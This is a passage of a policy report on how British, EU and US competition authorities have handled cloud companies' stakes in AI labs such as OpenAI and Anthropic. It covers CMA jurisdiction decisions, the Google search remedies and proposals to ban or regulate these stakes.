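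OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used them as leverage. OpenAI was then planning a corporate restructuring, and it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use the process to gain more influence. That gave OpenAI a reason to stress Microsoft's power, though the CMA's own reading of the documents supported much of the complaint.

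The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but could not decide its commercial policy. It gave particular weight to OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for compute. Microsoft had loosened its exclusivity only six weeks before the decision, and the CMA judged the partnership "in its current form". Companies can therefore affect the outcome by renegotiating during a review. The new terms gave OpenAI more freedom, as a critic would have wanted, but left its API exclusive to Azure.

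It is hard to tell how close the decision was, because the companies asked the CMA to remove confidential material and the published text has gaps in many of the places where it describes what Microsoft did. The CMA said its finding on jurisdiction did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

### Complaints about delay and political pressure

The CMA took almost 15 months to decide that it could not review the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Nearly all of that time came before the formal inquiry, which was launched on 4 March 2025 and decided the next day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The law firm Macfarlanes questioned why a case mainly about jurisdiction had taken so long.

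Foxglove, a digital rights group, blamed politics for the CMA's decision to drop its Microsoft-OpenAI probe. In January 2025 the government removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his ideas for promoting growth, and made Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, interim chair. In February it told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions". Foxglove's co-director Rosa Curling said the regulator had sat on the case for over a year and then found nothing wrong within weeks of Gurr's arrival, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

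Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, answered that the inquiry took so long because the relationship kept changing. He also said nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health", and that the CMA had to stay within the limits Parliament had set.

The change of chair can't explain the CMA's general approach, because the CMA had already decided under Bokkerink that three other AI partnerships did not qualify for review. Those cases were easier, though. The OpenAI case depended more on judgement, because the CMA says there is no "bright line" between material influence and de facto control. The public record doesn't show whether the pressure for growth affected that judgement.

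### The CMA's other four decisions

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French lab, was the simplest case. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares. Mistral got most of its compute elsewhere and could sell its models through other clouds, so the CMA found no material influence.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for a full UK merger review. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) lists several features that might together have given Amazon material influence, including its role as Anthropic's main cloud provider and its right to advise managers on significant business issues. But Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could not find a product for which the two companies reached the 25% share, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence.

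The CMA did decide whether Google had material influence over Anthropic, and concluded that it did not. Google held non-voting shares, had no board seat and had much the same right to advise Anthropic's managers as Amazon had. In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA reasoned that other investors had similar rights and might have different aims from Google. Contacts between the two companies were frequent but mostly technical, and Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on a single company. The inquiry also showed that important terms can stay hidden for a long time. Google first secured special rights in a side letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon.

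Microsoft's deal with Inflection was the only one of the five that counted as a merger, although Microsoft did not buy the company. In March 2024 it hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two of the founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA decided in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) that a team with the relevant know-how could be a business. To apply the share test, it counted ChatGPT as a Microsoft product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of UK visits to chatbots, and Inflection added no more than five percentage points. The CMA cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few users and competitors did not see it as much of a threat.

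| Deal | Decision | Gain of control? | Large enough? | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | Not decided | Not assessed |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No significant harm expected |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Not decided | No | Not assessed |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Turnover too low, share not decided | Not assessed |
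| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | No increase since 2019 | Not decided | Not assessed |

The CMA could thus review Microsoft's hiring of a minor competitor's staff, but not its $13 billion partnership with the leading lab.

### The European Commission

The Commission began looking at Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024 and added the Mistral deal to a broader review of generative AI the following month (Fortune, 2024). By May, Fortune was reporting that regulators saw no need for a formal merger investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, confirmed in June that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI.

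She also said the Commission was sending further questions about the contract's exclusivity clauses. Those questions came under the EU's antitrust rules, which prohibit abuses of a dominant position and agreements that restrict competition. These rules don't require a change of control and have no four-month limit. But the Commission has to show that a particular agreement or practice breaks them, whereas in a merger review it can act on a prediction.

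As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have opened a formal case on the clauses. Microsoft has since given up most of the exclusivity that prompted the questions, so a case now would largely concern past arrangements.

### The Run:ai dispute

Deals involving start-ups with small sales can fall below the EU thresholds, but Article 22 of the Merger Regulation lets national authorities refer them to the Commission. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission cannot accept a referral from a country that has no power to review the deal itself, as Foo Yun Chee of Reuters explained. The ruling soon led seven member states to withdraw their requests for the Commission to examine Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection.

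Some countries can "call in" deals below their normal thresholds, which may offer a way round the ruling. Italy used this power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, a start-up that makes software for managing AI chips, and then referred the deal to Brussels. Run:ai's revenues were negligible, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and the Commission cleared the purchase. Nvidia still sued, asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's acceptance of the referral, according to a summary of its application on EUR-Lex. It argues that Italy's call-in power is so loosely defined that companies can't know in advance which deals they need to report.

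Eight EU countries and Norway are supporting the Commission, while the Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group, is supporting Nvidia (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The General Court is expected to rule on 16 December 2026.

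The result of Nvidia's case could affect many future purchases of AI start-ups. A speaker at a Brussels conference, quoted by MLex, counted nine EU countries with call-in powers and another 12 that were due to get them. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may no longer be able to review small deals this way, although national authorities could still do so under their own laws.

The ruling will matter much less for the stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Article 22 lowers the size a deal must reach to be reviewed, but the buyer must still gain control. Amazon's 14.6% non-voting stake in Anthropic probably wouldn't count as control, even if the Commission won on every point.

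### What the reviews left undecided

British and EU authorities have not done a full competition assessment under their merger rules of any of the three main partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They made no finding on whether the deals caused harm.

Anthropic is unlikely to be too small for a British review again. At its mid-2026 rate of revenue, its UK sales would pass £100 million a year if British customers accounted for just 1% of the total. Google last bought Anthropic shares alongside the November 2026 listing, so the four-month limit for that purchase runs until about March 2027.

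The CMA would still have to show that the purchase gave Google material influence. Because the shares are non-voting, it would have to rely mainly on Anthropic's large commitment to buy compute from Google. Anthropic could answer, as it did in 2024, that it has other suppliers. Microsoft is even less constrained in Britain. It has had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it can buy more shares or sign new contracts without a merger review, as long as it does not gain de facto control.

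## How a ban could be imposed and what it would change

US merger law reaches further than the British or EU rules because it doesn't depend on control. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company to buy "any part" of another company's stock if doing so may substantially lessen competition. A US authority could therefore challenge Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic now, although it would have to persuade a court that the stakes are likely to harm competition. A general ban that didn't require proof of harm in each case would need a new statute.

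### What existing US law can reach

The best precedent for a challenge is the government's case against du Pont, a chemical company that bought 23% of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and also sold it paint and fabrics. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court held that the stake violated section 7 of the Clayton Act, despite the thirty-year delay. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares but give up most of the votes. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1961 and ordered du Pont to give up the shares. A supplier can therefore break the law by owning part of its customer, and giving up the votes may not be enough to fix the violation.

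Amazon and Google would probably rely on an exemption for shares bought "solely for investment", which applies as long as the holder doesn't use them to reduce competition. Their shares carry no votes, which helps their case. But the FTC found documents linking the early investments to cloud contracts, and a company that invests partly to win a customer is hard to describe as a pure investor. The exemption is a better fit for the shares Google bought alongside the IPO, at the same price as everyone else.

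Proving harm would be harder. The government would need to show that a stake of about 14% is likely to weaken competition substantially, even though Gemini and Claude compete hard and the lost incentive to compete is worth a few dollars in every hundred. It would have to show this separately for each stake.

Section 8 of the same act bars a person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. It might have applied to the director who once sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI, but it does not limit shareholdings.

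Exclusive contracts fall mainly under the Sherman Act of 1890, because the Clayton Act's rule on exclusive dealing covers only goods, and compute is a service. Courts usually ask how much of the market a contract closes to rivals and whether there is a good business reason for it. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and can reach somewhat further, but only the FTC can enforce it. If the agency tried to write a general rule under section 5, it would almost certainly face a lawsuit. In 2024 a federal court in Texas threw out the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses, holding that the agency had no power to make such rules.

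These laws would have had more to work on in 2023, before Microsoft gave up its exclusive hold on OpenAI's API.

### The Google search case

The closest thing to a test of such a ban came in a case about search engines. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, largely by paying browser developers, phone makers and carriers to make it the default. That November the Justice Department proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and give up its holdings in AI companies that might enter the search market, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*.

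Google had by then invested about $3 billion in Anthropic, which objected in February 2025. In a filing quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), Anthropic argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and hurt its ability to develop new products. It also called the remedy an "unjustified windfall" for its larger competitors, including Google, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Tries to Halt Government’s Plans for Google*.

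The Justice Department dropped its demand for the forced sale in March 2025, citing a risk of unintended consequences in the AI industry. It said it was still concerned that Google could use its "sizable capital to exercise influence in AI companies" (quoted in VideoWeek, 2025). It therefore asked that Google be required to report any new stake in, or partnership with, a company that controlled a generative AI product, and then wait 30 days before completing the deal.

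Anthropic objected to that as well. *Anthropic Can't Weigh In On Google Search Fix* (Perlman, 2025) reported that Mehta had refused in April to let the company take part in this phase of the case. In May, Anthropic and two industry groups filed a brief calling advance notice a "significant disincentive" that would probably stop Google from investing in smaller AI companies (Godoy, 2025, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*). This is hard to believe for large deals, because companies already have to report big purchases of voting shares and wait, usually 30 days, and they still make them. A month's delay and the lawyers' fees could matter more for a small investment.

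Mehta rejected the notice requirement in September 2025, but for a different reason. His ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), explains that Google broke the law through its distribution contracts, not through acquisitions or joint ventures. A court can't use one offence as grounds to police unrelated future ones. He also refused to order the sale of Chrome, because Google had not used it to impose any illegal restraint. For six years, however, Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and it must share some search data with competitors.

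The final judgment followed on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Both asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The AI stakes don't appear to be part of the appeal.

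A government that wants the stakes sold would do better to challenge the share purchase itself under section 7. The purchase would then be the violation, and a sale would undo it. Even so, judges have been reluctant to break up technology companies. After Mehta's ruling, ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that opposes such break-ups, correctly predicted that Google would also keep its advertising technology business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that the government has failed in all three of its attempts to win a break-up.

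Litigation is also slow. The search case began in October 2020 and is still on appeal. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft went from partly exclusive to fully exclusive to mostly open over about the same period.

### A new statute

Congress has often barred companies from combining two kinds of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 forbade railroads to carry most goods they had produced, because railroads that owned coal mines could deny freight cars to independent mines. In 1909 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a mining company in which it only held shares. Later rulings closed part of that gap, but a ban on cloud companies "owning" AI labs could similarly be read to let them hold shares.

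Banking law sets a more precise limit. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 keeps the parent companies of banks out of most other industries but lets them hold up to 5% of another company's voting shares. Copied word for word, that limit would not cover Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic. The Federal Reserve has a separate test for control, and since 2020 it has presumed control when an investor holds a third of a company's total equity, counting both voting and non-voting shares. Amazon and Google each hold well under a third of Anthropic.

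In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, cites both laws as precedents and offers a sample bill. Starting twelve months after enactment, the bill would forbid a cloud provider to "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that develops, sells or uses AI models. The provider also could not share staff or directors with such a business. It could still use AI to improve its own operations.

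This would go well beyond selling minority stakes, since Google would have to separate Gemini from its cloud. But it is unclear whether the draft covers the minority stakes themselves. One of its tests for control is owning 25% or more of a company's stock, profits or assets. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are well below that, and Microsoft's in OpenAI may be too.

That leaves "beneficial interest", which the draft defines as access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Amazon and Google can see some of Anthropic's prices and terms because they resell its models, and they would still see them after selling all their shares. Read literally, the definition could stop a cloud company from reselling a lab's models even if the company owned no part of the lab. A clearer bill would set a maximum share of a lab's equity or profits that a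 cloud company could hold, and would count non-voting shares towards it.

No bill now before Congress appears to bar cloud companies from holding stakes in AI labs. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 would have restricted conflicts of interest at large platforms, but neither passed. Ramzanali thinks they would probably have covered the three cloud giants. The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt, covers how the Defense Department buys cloud and AI services. It would limit what contractors can do with government data, but would not require any company to sell its stake in an AI lab. The Open Markets Institute welcomed the bill in *Open Markets makes statement on reintroduction of Protecting AI and Cloud Competition*.

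### Selling the Anthropic shares

Amazon and Google together hold about 3.71 billion Anthropic shares, worth about $308 billion at the offer price. They hold 3.8 times as many shares as the 980 million in the base offering of the largest IPO on record. The table uses Lichtenberg's figures from the November 2026 prospectus.

| | Amazon | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion | 3.71 billion |
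| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion | $308 billion |
| Amount invested | about $18 billion | about $33 billion | about $51 billion |
| Shares if Amazon converts all its notes | 3.48 billion | 1.77 billion | 5.25 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum purchases, unaffected by a sale | $110.0 billion | $121.3 billion | $231.3 billion |

Under a twelve-month deadline like the one in Ramzanali's bill, Amazon and Google would have to sell a block of shares as large as that base offering about every three months. Buyers would know that the sales were forced. Each 10% off the price would cost the two companies about $31 billion combined, and would also reduce the value of the shares held by Anthropic's employees and other investors. At the 21% federal corporate rate, tax on a gain of roughly $260 billion would be about $55 billion. If the ban also covered Amazon's notes, the companies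 could have to dispose of as many as 5.25 billion shares, worth $436 billion.

A longer timetable would make divestment easier. Du Pont distributed its General Motors shares to its own shareholders in three instalments between 1962 and 1965, after Congress passed a special law to reduce the tax. Amazon and Google could do something similar with their stakes in AI labs without having to find buyers, though many of the recipients might sell at once.

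Ramzanali argues that forced divestment need not hurt shareholders, because the company exchanges one asset for another and may be worth more afterwards. He is writing about spinning off whole cloud businesses, which can attract investors as separate companies. The argument is weaker for a minority stake in a listed company, because investors can already buy that company's shares.

Microsoft would have a different problem selling its stake in OpenAI, whose shares have no public market. If Microsoft bought nothing in the February 2026 funding round, its stake was worth about $197 billion at that round's price. Few private buyers could afford even a tenth of it.

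If Amazon and Google sold their shares in Anthropic, it would still depend on them. The money from the sale would go to the two companies rather than to Anthropic, which would still owe them at least $231 billion for compute.

A sale could even make that dependence riskier. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, which gives them some reason to serve it properly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they may put their own computing needs first, or those of "competitors in which they have invested". That danger would grow if Amazon had to sell its Anthropic shares but could keep its stake in OpenAI, so a ban would need to cover every lab at once.

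### Who would pay instead, and who would gain

Google's investment in Anthropic has grown from about $3 billion in February 2025 to about $33 billion. The Justice Department's original proposal would probably have blocked most of that $30 billion increase. Anthropic could surely have replaced the most recent part of the money through its IPO, but it is much less certain that it could have found a replacement in early 2025.

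The other obvious investors also have conflicts of interest. Google's last $10 billion was part of a $26 billion private placement alongside the IPO, and every other buyer that Lichtenberg names is a chip company or Microsoft. The AI Now Institute wants to bar chip designers from investing in AI developers too. A law barring both hyperscalers and chip designers would have shut out most of those buyers, leaving pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, ordinary venture capital and the stock market. These may be enough for a lab with billions in revenue but not for one that has yet to sell anything.

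Congress could exempt young labs from the ban, but an investor can have the most influence over a lab at that stage, when it has few other sources of money. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, for example, dated from its first investment. A better compromise might let cloud companies fund young labs on condition that they reduce their stakes once the lab reaches a set size. This would still make early funding somewhat more expensive for labs, because investors would pay less for shares they knew they would have to sell.

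A downturn would be the hardest time for such a rule. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026), the former telecoms regulator Tom Wheeler warns that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. A ban on stakes would prevent such takeovers, but it would also remove some of the few investors rich enough to keep a failing lab in business.

Google would lose the least of the cloud giants from a ban that covered only equity stakes. Unlike Amazon and Microsoft, it has a widely used model of its own, Gemini, and could invest the after-tax proceeds from selling its Anthropic shares in it. That would increase competition between Google and Anthropic, which is part of the aim. But it would also benefit the company that already works in every layer of the industry, and Gemini is Google's main reason to deny compute to rival labs.

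Forcing Google to choose between Gemini and its cloud would deal with that motive, but it could also leave Anthropic without one of its largest suppliers. Ramzanali's bill exempts companies that use their data centres only for themselves, as Meta does, so Google could comply by keeping Gemini and no longer renting out its computers. To prevent this, the bill would need to require the sale of the cloud business as a working company.

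If the aim is to keep investors competing hard, a ban should cover non-voting shares, convertible notes and profit-sharing rights, because a claim on profits gives investors a reason to compete less. Until October 2025, Microsoft's interest in OpenAI was a capped share of profits, so a law covering only "shares" would have missed the largest partnership. If the aim is only to stop cloud companies from controlling labs, votes and supply contracts matter more, and the ban could reasonably allow a 14% non-voting stake.

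### Rules that leave ownership alone

A non-discrimination rule would deal more directly with access to compute. Ramzanali's bill would require cloud providers to offer the same access, prices and quality of service to similar customers, including those they own or have invested in. Providers could not favour a partner when capacity is short, or use private information about customers for their other businesses. The rule would apply to Google's treatment of a Gemini competitor even if Google owned no shares in any outside lab.

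Deciding which customers are similar is difficult. Anthropic, which has promised Amazon $110 billion, is plainly a different sort of customer from a start-up renting a few hundred chips. Ramzanali would deal with this by banning volume discounts and discounts for committed spending outright. That would help start-ups but could raise costs for Anthropic, which presumably got better prices in return for its commitments. A regulator would also need real technical knowledge to tell a biased queue for chips from an ordinary shortage.

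The labs can discriminate too. In June 2025 Anthropic gave the coding start-up Windsurf five days' notice that it was cutting off direct access to some Claude models, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, use the case to argue that model providers need their own non-discrimination rule. They prefer an act of Congress to an FTC rule, a court order or a voluntary promise. Mehta's ruling supports their doubts about the courts, since he refused to stop Google from favouring its own products, a practice the trial had not found illegal.

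Europe has moved further on conduct rules. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to help customers switch providers, and it abolishes switching charges from 12 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations, which it expected to take about a year, into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, its rulebook for the largest platforms. In Britain, a CMA inquiry recommended in July 2025 that the regulator consider special conduct rules for the same two companies. In *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Open Markets Institute asks the EU to add requirements for non-discriminatory access and pricing, a common marketplace for compute and public reporting of capacity. Its seven requests do not include a ban on equity stakes.

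The mildest alternative to a ban would be to require advance notice of deals, which current rules often don't. US law generally requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares, so a non-voting stake can go unreported however much it costs. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to tell the European Commission about planned mergers, but only those that involve control. Britain requires Google to report some purchases that take it to 15% or more of a company, but its Anthropic stake is 13.4%. Congress could extend the US requirement to non-voting shares, convertible notes and the supply contracts signed with them. Notice would not stop any deal by itself, but regulators would learn of the terms sooner. The CMA learned of Google's special rights in Anthropic about eighteen months late, and would have known of them from the start if a filing had been required.
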